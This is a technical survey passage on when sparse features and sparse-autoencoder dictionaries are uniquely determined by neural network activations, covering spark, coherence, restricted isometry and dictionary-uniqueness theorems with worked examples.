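# Identifiability of sparse features from neural network activations

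## Sparse features, activations and what it means to identify them

For each input, every layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks from their internal workings, often treat this vector as a sum of a few meaningful directions called features. One feature might represent French text and another mentions of a dog. Identifiability is the question of whether the activations determine these features. If they do, two researchers who start from the same activations and the same assumptions must find the same features. Otherwise, different sets of features can fit the data equally well, and the phrase "the features of the model" has no definite meaning.

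Statisticians and signal-processing researchers asked when data have a single sparse decomposition long before anyone asked the same question about language models. The question has become pressing because people now act on the features they find. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, describe identifiability as a "bare minimum" requirement for uses such as steering or overseeing a model.

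### Directions and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network stores a concept as a direction in activation space. The standard example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, describe an activation as the sum of the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its feature's value. The activation is linear in the feature values, but the features themselves may be complicated functions of the input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts have linear features, from a weak version, in which some do. They find support for the weak version and many counterexamples to the strong one.

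A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, a network stores more features than the space has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. The networks stored more than two, along overlapping directions, when the features were sparse, meaning rarely active.

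*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of why sparsity helps. Two independent features each equal 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, and only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$, is stored. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is active, and −1 means that only the second is. The code fails only when both are active, because the difference is then 0, the same as when neither is. At $p = 0.05$ that happens on one input in 400. A simple nonlinear readout then recovers about 95% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout recovers half.

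Barez and colleagues stress that it is still a hypothesis that large language models store features along overlapping directions. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can also happen without overlap. Shi and colleagues take two features stored along perpendicular directions and rotate both by 45 degrees. Every neuron then responds to both features, yet the features still don't overlap and no information is lost.

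Put together, the two hypotheses give the model

$$x = Dz + \varepsilon .$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector with $n$ entries. The dictionary $D$ is a matrix whose $m$ columns are directions called atoms, and it is overcomplete when $m > n$. The vector $z$ is a sparse code with at most $k$ nonzero entries, whose positions form its support, and $\varepsilon$ is the error $x - Dz$. A true feature is an atom, together with its coefficient, in the process assumed to have generated the activations.

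For example, Nelson and colleagues worked with layer 12 of Pythia-160M, a small open language model, whose activations have $n = 768$ entries. They fitted $m = 4{,}096$ atoms, more than five per dimension, and allowed $k = 40$ of them, about 1%, to be active on any input. There are roughly $3 \times 10^{96}$ possible supports (4,096 choose 40).

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

Neuroscientists used decompositions of this form to model the brain. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns, which resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. Around the same time, signal-processing researchers were developing methods to represent a signal using a few elements of a given overcomplete dictionary, and soon after, methods to learn the dictionary as well. These methods typically run a separate optimisation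 to find the code of each data point, which does not scale to the billions of activations that a language model produces.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces that optimisation with a single pass through a small network. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a learned matrix and applies a function that sets most of the results to zero. Its decoder multiplies the surviving numbers by the dictionary:

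$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b)\big), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz + b .$$

The entries of $z$ are the SAE's hidden units, or latents, and $b$ is a learned offset. Training adjusts $W$, $D$ and $b$ to reduce the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$. There are two main ways to make $z$ sparse. The older design uses a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the absolute values in $z$. Designers then usually hold the atoms at unit length, because training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms to match, without making the codes any sparser. A TopK SAE has no penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero.

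SAEs appealed to interpretability researchers because they might undo superposition. In 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* described an early test. The team generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as there were dimensions, and trained a plain SAE with an L1 penalty on these activations. The decoder's atoms came out close to the known directions. This somewhat surprised the team, who had thought the SAE might reconstruct the data well with quite different atoms.

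### Why factorisation alone settles nothing

That worry had a solid basis. Collect many activations as the columns of a matrix $X$ and their codes as the columns of $Z$, and leave out the error, so that $X = DZ$. For any invertible $m \times m$ matrix $Q$,

$$DZ = (DQ)(Q^{-1}Z).$$

The right-hand side uses a different dictionary and different codes but reproduces the data exactly. There are infinitely many such $Q$, so we cannot use perfect reconstruction to choose between the dictionaries.

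A case with two dimensions and two atoms shows both the problem and the remedy. Let the atoms be $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and suppose that each activation uses only one of them. Now take

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The new atoms are $(1, 0)$ and $(1.6, 0.8)$. Four activations then have these codes:

| Activation | Code with the original atoms | Code with the new atoms |
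|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 0) | (3, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| (1.2, 1.6) | (0, 2) | (−2, 2) |

Both dictionaries reconstruct all four activations exactly, but the new one needs two atoms for each of the last two. Requiring one atom per activation therefore excludes this $Q$ and nearly every other. The activation $(2, 0)$ has the original code $(2, 0)$, so its new code is twice the first column of $Q^{-1}$, and that column can have only one nonzero entry. The activation $(0.6, 0.8)$ likewise limits the second column to one nonzero entry. The two entries must be in different rows, because otherwise $Q^{-1}$ would not be invertible. The only matrices left are those that swap the atoms or leave them in place, and multiply each by some nonzero number.

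If the rule allowed two atoms per activation, every $Q$ would be admissible again. Without the last two activations, the data would not constrain the direction of the second atom. Sparsity identifies a dictionary only when the sparsity limit is tight enough and the atoms occur in enough different combinations, with enough variation in their coefficients.

Overcomplete dictionaries add an ambiguity that the two-atom case lacks. With 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions, the vectors $v$ with $Dv = 0$ form a space of at least 3,328 dimensions, and adding any of them to a code leaves the activation unchanged. So even if the true dictionary is known, infinitely many codes produce each activation. Whether only one of them is sparse depends on how the atoms are arranged, which can be measured with quantities such as spark and mutual coherence.

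Elhage and colleagues describe a related ambiguity that is easy to confuse with this one. Multiplying a network's word embeddings by an invertible matrix $M$, and the weights that read them by $M^{-1}$, changes the axes of the activations but not what the network computes. The coordinate axes of such a layer therefore have no special meaning. This change transforms the activations and the atoms together, $MX = (MD)Z$, and leaves the codes $Z$ unchanged. The ambiguity in $Q$ is different because it remains even when the axes are fixed.

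### What "identifiable" means

Three changes to a dictionary are harmless because they don't alter the contributions that add up to each activation. We can list the atoms in a different order, double an atom's length and halve its coefficients, or reverse an atom's direction and flip the sign of its coefficients.

The exact definition starts from a class of permitted explanations, for example all pairs $(D, Z)$ in which $D$ has $m$ columns and every column of $Z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. The observations $X$ identify the dictionary and the codes within that class if any two permitted pairs with $DZ = D'Z' = X$ satisfy

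$$D' = DP\Lambda, \qquad Z' = \Lambda^{-1}P^{\top}Z$$

for some permutation matrix $P$, which reorders the atoms, and some invertible diagonal matrix $\Lambda$, which rescales them. Unit-length atoms restrict the entries of $\Lambda$ to 1 and −1. If the coefficients must also be positive, as in a ReLU SAE, only the order stays open.

Identifiability is thus relative to a class. The same activations may identify a dictionary among those that use at most 10 atoms at a time, but not among those that use up to 40. The definition allows at most one permitted explanation, so there may be none. With real data, where $\varepsilon$ is never zero, we need an approximate version in which any two explanations that fit nearly as well as the best one have nearly the same atoms.

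The SAE literature also uses "identifiable" in two other ways. Barez and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if training recovers the generating dictionary and codes, up to order and scale. Nelson and colleagues instead require that two SAEs trained independently on unlimited data from the same distribution end with dictionaries and codes that match within some tolerance, up to the order and sign of the atoms. The tolerance has to be small, or the definition excludes very little. They choose this definition because anyone can test it, whereas nobody has the true features of a language model to compare against. If two runs disagree, at least one did not recover the true features, but runs that agree may share the same mistake.

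### Five claims in one phrase

A researcher who talks about "the features of the model" may be making any of five claims, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the next.

1. A sparse generating set exists. Some dictionary of limited size produces the activations from a few atoms at a time, with little error. The limit on size matters, because a dictionary with one atom for every recorded activation fits any data whatever. In the Pythia setting, Nelson and colleagues report that a TopK SAE left a mean squared error of 0.166 on activations scaled to unit length, about a sixth of the squared length. Part of that comes from the SAE and not from the sparse model itself: a variant with a more powerful encoder, which also permits negative coefficients, reached 0.148 with the same number of atoms and the same $k$.

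2. The set is unique. This is identifiability proper, and it presupposes existence. A uniqueness theorem applied to activations that have no sparse generating set is true and irrelevant.

3. An algorithm can find it. A unique answer may still be out of reach, since nobody can search $10^{96}$ supports. Even with the dictionary known, finding the best $k$-sparse code for a single vector is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Algorithms that provably succeed need further assumptions.

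4. A given SAE has found it. Conjecture could check this because the team had made the data: for each true direction they took the highest cosine similarity with any learned atom, and averaged the results. When they set the L1 penalty too low, the SAE reconstructed the activations well and recovered the directions badly, so a low loss on a real network cannot stand in for the missing comparison. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs differing only in their random seed learn partly different latents. That counts directly against the claim that any one of those SAEs has found the whole set. It leaves uniqueness undecided, because a single correct dictionary might exist that the training keeps missing.

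5. The network uses it. The first four claims concern the activations, whereas this one concerns what later layers do with them. A direction can be the only sparse explanation of a pattern in the data while the rest of the network ignores it. To test for use, a researcher has to intervene. Barez and colleagues ask whether removing a feature removes the matching behaviour, whether activating it alone produces that behaviour, and whether the effect stays confined to the concept. The converse also fails: as Shi and colleagues point out, a later layer may use a feature whose value nobody can reconstruct accurately from the activation.

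## When a sparse code is unique for known directions

Suppose we know the true dictionary $D$ and need only the code of one activation $x$. Infinitely many codes reproduce $x$, but sparsity determines the code if only one of them has at most $k$ nonzero entries. If several do, we cannot tell which features were active even with $D$ known, and the problem would be no easier if we also had to learn $D$.

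### Spark

The spark of a matrix is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of columns. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, introduced the term, a blend of "sparse" and "rank". They proved that if a code for $x$ has fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ nonzero entries, every other code for $x$ has more nonzero entries.

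The proof takes a few lines. Let $z$ and $z'$ be two different codes for $x$. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the nonzero entries of $z - z'$ pick out a linearly dependent set of atoms, and there must be at least $\text{spark}(D)$ of them. An entry of $z - z'$ can be nonzero only where $z$ or $z'$ is nonzero. Writing $\|z\|_0$ for the number of nonzero entries in $z$, we get

$$\|z\|_0 + \|z'\|_0 \ge \text{spark}(D).$$

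If $z$ uses fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ atoms, $z'$ must use more than $\text{spark}(D)/2$. Irina Gorodnitsky and Bhaskar Rao had already proved a special case in 1997, for matrices in which any $n$ columns are linearly independent.

*Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (Kutyniok, 2012) explains why the condition is also necessary. If some set of $2k$ or fewer atoms is linearly dependent, a nontrivial combination of them adds up to zero. We can split that combination into two groups of at most $k$ atoms and move one group to the other side of the equation, which gives two different $k$-sparse codes for the same activation.

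Three atoms in a plane show both cases. Take $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $d_3 = (0, 1)$. No two are parallel, but any three vectors in a plane are dependent, so the spark is 3. Codes with one nonzero entry are unique, because 1 is less than 3/2. Codes with two are not:

$$(0.6,\ 1.6) = 0.6\,d_1 + 1.6\,d_3 = d_2 + 0.8\,d_3 = 2\,d_2 - 0.6\,d_1 .$$

One weakness of spark is that nobody knows how to compute it efficiently. To guarantee unique codes at $k = 40$, we would have to confirm that every set of 80 atoms is linearly independent, and 4,096 atoms contain about $10^{170}$ such sets. *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property* (2012) proves that computing spark is NP-hard, which researchers had usually claimed without proof.

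Spark's other weakness is that it doesn't account for near-dependence. Two unit-length atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99 are independent, so they don't lower the spark. But they are only 0.14 apart, so an error of length 0.07 can make an activation of one atom fit the other equally well.

### Mutual coherence

The mutual coherence $\mu$ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different atoms. Anyone can compute it by comparing all the pairs, and it gives a lower limit on the spark:

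$$\text{spark}(D) \ge 1 + \frac{1}{\mu}.$$

To see why, suppose that $p$ unit-length atoms satisfy $c_1 d_1 + \dots + c_p d_p = 0$, numbered so that $c_1$ has the largest absolute value. Taking the inner product of both sides with $d_1$ gives

$$|c_1| = \Big|\sum_{i=2}^{p} c_i \langle d_1, d_i\rangle\Big| \le (p-1)\,\mu\,|c_1| ,$$

and therefore $p \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. In words, if the atoms barely overlap, it takes many of them to cancel one. A code is therefore unique whenever $k < \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 1/\mu)$. For the three atoms in the plane, $\mu$ is 0.8 and the limit on $k$ is 1.125, which correctly allows one active atom and no more.

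Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) prove in *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* that two fast methods recover the sparsest code under the same coherence condition. Orthogonal matching pursuit picks the atom that best fits what is left of $x$, refits the coefficients of all the atoms picked so far, and repeats. L1 minimisation picks, among all the codes that reproduce $x$, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves without trying each possible support. For $x = (0.6, 0.8)$ in the plane, the code that uses only $d_2$ has a sum of 1, while $0.6\,d_1 + 0.8\,d_3$ has a sum of 1.4, so L1 minimisation chooses the single-atom code.

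L1 minimisation always returns a code, even when no unique sparse code exists. For the activation $(0.6, 1.6)$ it returns $d_2 + 0.8\,d_3$, because those coefficients have the smallest sum of absolute values, 1.8. If the activation had come from $d_1$ and $d_3$, this code would be wrong, and the output would not show the error.

### Restricted isometry

A matrix has the restricted isometry property of order $k$ if, for some $\delta$ below 1,

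$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every $z$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries. The smallest such $\delta$ is written $\delta_k$. If $\delta_{2k}$ is below 1, no nonzero vector with $2k$ or fewer nonzero entries satisfies $Dz = 0$, so the spark exceeds $2k$ and $k$-sparse codes are unique. The property also gives a margin, because two $k$-sparse codes that differ a lot must produce activations that differ a lot. Kutyniok states that L1 minimisation recovers every $k$-sparse code exactly if $\delta_{2k} < \sqrt{2} - 1 \approx 0.414$, a limit that later work raised to 0.473. If the true code is only approximately sparse, the error is proportional to whatever lies outside its $k$ largest entries.

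Noise tolerance doesn't strictly need restricted isometry. Suppose that $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the error $\varepsilon$ has length at most $\eta$, and that we choose the sparsest code $\hat z$ that reproduces $x$ to within $\eta$. Donoho, Elad and Temlyakov (2006), in *Stable Recovery of Sparse Overcomplete Representations in the Presence of Noise*, showed that $\hat z$ stays close to $z$ if the code is sparse enough for the coherence condition. Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten (2010), in *On the stable recovery of the sparsest overcomplete representations in presence of noise*, extended this to every $k$ below half the spark:

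$$\|\hat z - z\| \le \frac{2\eta}{\sigma_{2k}} .$$

Here $\sigma_{2k}$ is the smallest value of $\|Dv\|_2$ over unit-length vectors $v$ with at most $2k$ nonzero entries. It is positive whenever $2k$ is less than the spark, but it can be very small. For the two atoms with a cosine similarity of 0.99, it is 0.1, so the error in the code can be 20 times $\eta$.

Checking restricted isometry is no easier than computing the spark. *Certifying the restricted isometry property is hard* (2012) proves this by showing that a suitably scaled integer matrix, with $\delta$ set extremely close to 1, has the property of order $K$ exactly when its spark exceeds $K$.

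### The guarantees for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions

The three conditions give very different answers for the running example, where 40 atoms are active at a time.

| Condition | What it gives for $n = 768$, $m = 4{,}096$ | Can we check it for a given dictionary? |
|---|---|---|
| Spark | Unique codes up to $k = 384$, if any 768 atoms are independent | Not efficiently |
| Mutual coherence | Unique codes up to $k = 15$ at the very best | Yes, by comparing 8.4 million pairs |
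| Restricted isometry | $k = 40$ needs about 185 dimensions, times an unknown constant | Not efficiently |

Any 769 vectors in a 768-dimensional space are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most 769. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a matrix of independent Gaussian entries reaches this maximum with probability 1. The uniqueness limit is then half of 769, or 384.5, far above the 40 nonzero entries in a code. But a slight random perturbation gives any matrix the maximum spark, even one with many near-duplicate atoms, so a spark of 769 is weak evidence that the codes are stable.

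The figure of 15 comes from the Welch bound, which limits how far apart $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions can be:

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{3328}{768 \times 4095}} \approx 0.0325 .$$

Even for a perfectly spread dictionary, the guarantee therefore covers only codes with fewer than $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 30.7) \approx 15.9$ active atoms. With random directions, the largest cosine similarity among the 8.4 million pairs will be around 0.19, and the guarantee covers only three active atoms. Covering 40 would require a coherence below 1/79, which the Welch bound rules out for 4,096 atoms in fewer than about 2,470 dimensions.

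Limits based on $\mu$ are low partly because the most correlated pair of atoms alone determines $\mu$. *Improved Sparsity Thresholds Through Dictionary Splitting* (Kuppinger, Durisi and Bölcskei, 2009) obtains better limits by dividing the dictionary into two parts and using the coherence within each part as well as $\mu$. However, its limit for uniqueness never exceeds $1/\mu$, so it stays below 31 here.

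Kutyniok gives the number of dimensions a random Gaussian matrix needs for restricted isometry as proportional to $\delta^{-2} k \log(m/k)$. The factor $k \log(m/k)$ is $40 \times \ln(102.4) \approx 185$, well below 768. But the theorem on L1 minimisation needs the property at order 80, where this factor is 315, and setting $\delta$ to 0.414 multiplies that by almost six, to about 1,840.

We can also test the condition directly. A standard result on random matrices implies that a matrix of 80 Gaussian atoms in 768 dimensions typically multiplies the squared lengths of vectors by factors from about 0.46 to 1.75. So $\delta_{80}$ is at least 0.75, and even rescaling the whole matrix can't bring it below about 0.58. The theorem therefore does not apply to random atoms in the running example, though L1 minimisation may still work on most codes. A later section on independently trained dictionaries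 covers measurements of restricted isometry on SAEs.

Spark is therefore the only one of the three that covers $k = 40$, but the error in real activations weakens its guarantee. Nelson and colleagues reported a mean squared error of 0.166 for their TopK SAE, which corresponds to an error of length 0.41. With unit-length atoms, $\sigma_{2k}$ is at most 1, so if the sparse model itself left an error that large, the bound of Babaie-Zadeh and Jutten would allow the code to be wrong by at least 0.8, which is nearly the length of the whole activation.

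### Worst cases and typical cases

All these guarantees cover every $k$-sparse code, including the worst case. *The Sparsity Gap* (Tropp, 2010) gives the example of a dictionary made of spikes (vectors with a single nonzero entry) and sinusoids. If $n$ is a perfect square, the sum of $\sqrt{n}$ evenly spaced spikes is also a sum of $\sqrt{n}$ sinusoids. In 784 dimensions, this gives one activation two different codes of 28 atoms each. So no guarantee based on coherence alone can hold for $k$ much larger than $\sqrt{n}$.

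But such activations are rare. Take four atoms in three dimensions:

$$d_1 = (1,0,0), \quad d_2 = (0,1,0), \quad d_3 = (0,0,1), \quad d_4 = (1,1,1).$$

Any three of these directions are linearly independent, so the spark is 4 and the theorem doesn't guarantee unique codes at $k = 2$. For example, $(1,1,0)$ equals both $d_1 + d_2$ and $d_4 - d_3$. But the combinations of $d_1$ and $d_2$ fill one plane, the combinations of $d_3$ and $d_4$ fill another, and the two planes meet in a single line. If we draw the coefficients of $d_1$ and $d_2$ at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of landing on that line is zero.

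Tropp generalizes this. Let $S$ be the support of the true code, with independent atoms and random coefficients, and let $T$ be another set of atoms. With probability 1, the atoms in $T$ can reproduce the activation only if their span contains the span of $S$. Otherwise, the two spans intersect in a lower-dimensional subspace of the span of $S$, which a random activation misses with probability 1. Since there are finitely many sets $T$, this rules out all such sets at once.

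The rule roughly doubles the sparsity limit from spark. Any other set of at most $k$ atoms is missing at least one atom of $S$. If any $k + 1$ atoms are independent, that missing atom is not a combination of the other set's atoms, so the other set can't reproduce all the combinations of $S$. Typical codes are then unique for every $k$ up to $\text{spark}(D) - 2$, which is 767 in the running example instead of 384.

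Tropp also derives limits on alternative codes from coherence, which we can compute. At the smallest possible coherence of 0.0325, for a typical activation of 40 atoms, any second code made of entirely different atoms must use at least 155. Any other code with 40 atoms must share at least 39 of them with the true code. These limits weaken quickly as coherence rises, and at 0.19, the value for random directions, they rule out no alternative codes.

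Another of Tropp's results allows higher coherence but requires the support to be random as well as the coefficients. If the atoms are evenly spread over the space and $\mu$ is below a constant divided by $\log m$, almost all supports of up to a second constant times $n/\log m$ atoms give unique codes. Since $n / \ln m$ is about 92, supports of 40 atoms are small enough if the second constant, whose value is unknown, is at least 0.43.

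Typical-case uniqueness may not carry over to neural networks, whose features do not become active at random. If a network always activated $d_1$ and $d_2$ with equal strength, every activation would fall on the line where two codes exist. Noise also weakens the argument, because typical-case uniqueness concerns exact equality. A random activation has probability zero of landing on the line but a good chance of landing close to it. For example, the activation $(1, 0.9, 0)$ is not on the line, so its two-atom code is unique, but $d_3$ and $d_4$ reproduce it with an error of only 0.07.

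### Non-negative coefficients

A ReLU SAE allows only non-negative coefficients, which removes some rival codes. In the three-dimensional example, $d_4 - d_3$ is no longer a permitted code for $(1,1,0)$, and every non-negative code with two active atoms becomes unique. Up to scaling, the only dependency among the four atoms is $d_1 + d_2 + d_3 - d_4 = 0$, which has three coefficients of one sign and one of the other. The difference between two non-negative 2-sparse codes has at most two entries of each sign, so it cannot be a nonzero multiple of this dependency.

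Two different non-negative $k$-sparse codes can give the same activation only if some dependency among the atoms has at most $k$ positive and at most $k$ negative coefficients. Spark is the smallest number of nonzero coefficients in any dependency, regardless of their signs. Requiring non-negative coefficients doesn't always make the code unique. Of the three codes for $(0.6, 1.6)$ in the plane, it excludes $2\,d_2 - 0.6\,d_1$ but leaves the other two.

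For some dictionaries, a sufficiently sparse non-negative code is the only non-negative code, sparse or dense, that produces its activation. *A Unique "Nonnegative" Solution to an Underdetermined System* (2010) proves that this holds with overwhelming probability for dictionaries of random zeros and ones. The permitted number of active atoms grows in proportion to $m$ if $n$ does too.

Atoms of zeros and ones cannot cancel each other when all the coefficients are positive, because none of them has a negative entry. But with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, some combination of all the atoms with positive coefficients almost certainly adds up to zero. Adding any positive multiple of this combination to a non-negative code gives another non-negative code for the same activation, so a ReLU SAE with such a dictionary still needs the limit on $k$ to make its codes unique.

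## When the feature directions themselves are unique

If $D$ is unknown too, we must infer the atoms and the codes together from the activations. The codes must still be unique once $D$ is known, so we keep the condition from the previous section that any $2k$ atoms are linearly independent, and call it the spark condition. The data must also contain enough different supports, with enough variation in the coefficients within each. For example, if two atoms always occur together in the same proportion, the data determine only their weighted sum.

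Below, $D$ is the true dictionary. A rival $D'$ is any other matrix with $m$ columns that can express each activation as a linear combination of at most $k$ of its columns. A later section on dictionary size covers rivals with more or fewer columns.

### Conditions on both dictionaries

Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that $D'$ must equal $D$, up to the order and scale of the atoms, under these assumptions:

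- Both dictionaries satisfy the spark condition.
- Every code, in $D$ and in $D'$, has exactly $k$ nonzero entries.
- Each of the $\binom{m}{k}$ possible supports occurs in at least $k+1$ codes, again in both.
- Any $k+1$ activations with the same support span $k$ dimensions.
- Any $k+1$ activations that do not all have the same support span $k+1$ dimensions.

The last two conditions mean that $k+1$ activations are linearly dependent exactly when they share a support. We can therefore tell from the data alone which activations share a support, so $D$ and $D'$ must group them in the same way.

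Cohen and Gillis (2018), in *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning*, object that the final condition, though mild in practice, comes close to assuming uniqueness. The conditions on $D'$ also make the theorem hard to apply to a learned dictionary, because SAE training doesn't guarantee that every set of $2k$ atoms is linearly independent or that every possible support occurs. An SAE could reconstruct the activations perfectly and still violate these conditions, in which case the theorem would not apply.

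*When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) removed all the conditions on the rival dictionary $D'$ except that it has $m$ columns and its codes have at most $k$ nonzero entries. If the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data are rich enough, any method that reconstructs each activation exactly from at most $k$ of $m$ atoms has found the true dictionary.

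### The proof for one active atom

Let $k = 1$, so that the spark condition says that no atom is zero and no two atoms are parallel. Suppose the data contain each atom once, as the activations $d_1, \dots, d_m$. The rival reproduces each of them from a single atom of its own, so for every $i$ there is a number $c_i$ and an index $\pi(i)$ with

$$d_i = c_i\, d'_{\pi(i)} .$$

No $c_i$ is zero, because $d_i$ is not zero. If $\pi(i) = \pi(j)$ for two different atoms, then $d_i$ and $d_j$ are both multiples of the same rival atom and hence parallel, which the spark condition rules out. So $\pi$ is one-to-one. Since there are only $m$ rival atoms, $\pi$ is a permutation, and every rival atom is a true atom rescaled.

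When the atoms of $D$ and $D'$ match up to order and scale, the codes do too. If an activation has a one-atom code in $D$ and another in $D'$, reordering and rescaling the entries of the $D'$ code gives a second one-atom code in $D$. One-atom codes in $D$ are unique, so the two codes in $D$ are the same.

### The proof for several active atoms

With $k = 2$, a single activation no longer reveals an atom, because it is a mixture of two. Five atoms in four dimensions show how the argument changes:

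$$d_1, \dots, d_4 = \text{the four coordinate axes}, \qquad d_5 = (1,1,1,1).$$

Any four of the five atoms are linearly independent, so two-atom codes are unique. Each of the ten pairs of atoms spans a plane. Suppose we have 20 activations from each pair, 200 in all, and that any two activations from the same pair are linearly independent.

Twenty activations use $d_1$ and $d_2$. The rival also has only ten pairs of atoms, so by the pigeonhole principle it must code at least two of these 20 activations with the same pair. Those two activations are linearly independent, so they span the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$. They also lie in the plane of the rival pair, so the two planes are the same. The same argument applies to every pair, so the rival's ten planes are the ten true planes.

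We find individual atoms by intersecting planes. The rival dictionary's planes for the pairs $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$ are two different true planes, and both contain $d'_1$. Two different true planes share a line only if their pairs share an atom, and that line is then the atom's direction. So $d'_1$ is a true atom, up to scale, and the same argument applies to the other four.

The general proof has the same structure:

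1. Use $k\binom{m}{k}$ activations from each support, with any $k$ of them linearly independent. The rival must give at least $k$ of them the same support, because it has only $\binom{m}{k}$ supports.
2. Those $k$ activations span the same $k$-dimensional space as the $k$ true atoms, so the $k$ rival atoms span that space too. Different supports in $D$ span different spaces, so this pairs every true support with one rival support, and any $k$ rival atoms are independent.
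3. Take any $k-1$ rival atoms and add one further atom in two different ways. The two resulting spaces are the spans of two different sets of true atoms, $S$ and $T$. A vector in both spaces has only one $k$-sparse code in $D$, so that code can use only the atoms that $S$ and $T$ share, of which there are at most $k-1$. The $k-1$ rival atoms lie in the intersection and are independent, so they span exactly the same space as $k-1$ true atoms.
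4. Repeat the third step with $k-2$ atoms, then $k-3$, until it reaches single atoms. The proof for $k=1$ finishes the argument.

### How many activations the theorem requires

This proof uses $k\binom{m}{k}$ activations for each of the $\binom{m}{k}$ supports, or $k\binom{m}{k}^2$ in total. With this many activations, one fixed set of codes works for every dictionary that satisfies the spark condition.

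Far fewer activations are enough when the coefficients are random. Hillar and Sommer fix a dictionary and draw $k+1$ codes for each support, with coefficients uniform between 0 and 1. With probability 1, any $k+1$ of the activations are dependent only if they share a support, so the data automatically meet the last condition of Aharon and colleagues. Activations that share a support under the rival span at most $k$ dimensions, so any $k+1$ of them are dependent and must come from the same true support. Each true support has only $k+1$ activations, so no rival support can hold more than that. Since there are $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ activations and $\binom{m}{k}$ rival supports, each rival support holds exactly $k+1$, all from the same true support, and the intersection argument applies as before. The five-atom example needs 30 activations instead of 200.

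The running example has $3 \times 10^{96}$ possible supports, so the deterministic theorem requires about $4 \times 10^{194}$ activations and the random version about $10^{98}$. A training set of $5 \times 10^8$ tokens gives one activation per token. If all supports were equally likely, the probability that any two of those activations shared a support would be about $4 \times 10^{-80}$. The random version requires 41 activations for every support. More data would not bring a real dataset appreciably closer to that.

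The theorem shows that sparse data can determine an overcomplete dictionary, but no dataset that a language model could produce would meet its condition. A dataset with too few activations may still determine its dictionary, because the condition is only sufficient. The required number of activations is large because the proof allows for a worst case in which a rival dictionary spreads the activations from one support over all of its own supports. A rival that does this and still reconstructs every activation exactly may not exist.

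Hillar and Sommer expected that much less data would be enough, and pointed to experiments with images. In one, a random matrix compressed 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images to half their size. The atoms learned from the compressed patches looked like noise. But if sparse codes are unique, the codes for the compressed patches should also describe the original patches, since the compression changes only the atoms. Correlating the codes with the original patches did recover the usual localised, oriented patterns. So a researcher can't tell from the appearance of the atoms alone whether a method has found the right codes.

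### Which supports have to occur

Real data never contain all possible combinations of features, so it matters which combinations uniqueness requires. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) proves uniqueness from a much smaller collection of supports, provided that every atom occurs in the same number $r$ of supports and that the supports containing a given atom have no other atom in common. The second condition makes it possible to isolate an atom by intersecting the spans of all the supports that contain it.

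One way to satisfy both conditions is to arrange the atoms in a circle and use every run of $k$ neighbours as a support. This takes only $m$ supports, or 4,096 in the running example. If $k$ is the square root of $m$, even fewer are enough. With 64 active atoms out of 4,096, we can write the atoms in a 64-by-64 grid and use the rows and columns as the 128 supports, since each atom is the only one in both its row and its column.

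The five atoms in four dimensions show what goes wrong when a support is missing. The circular arrangement uses the pairs $\{1,2\}$, $\{2,3\}$, $\{3,4\}$, $\{4,5\}$ and $\{5,1\}$. Suppose that $\{5,1\}$ never occurs, so that $d_1$ appears only alongside $d_2$. Then the rival dictionary that replaces $d_1 = (1,0,0,0)$ with $d'_1 = (1,-1,0,0)$ and keeps the other four atoms fits just as well:

| Activation | Code in the true dictionary | Code in the rival dictionary |
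|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0, 0) | $2d_1 + d_2$ | $2d'_1 + 3d_2$ |
| (1, 3, 0, 0) | $d_1 + 3d_2$ | $d'_1 + 4d_2$ |
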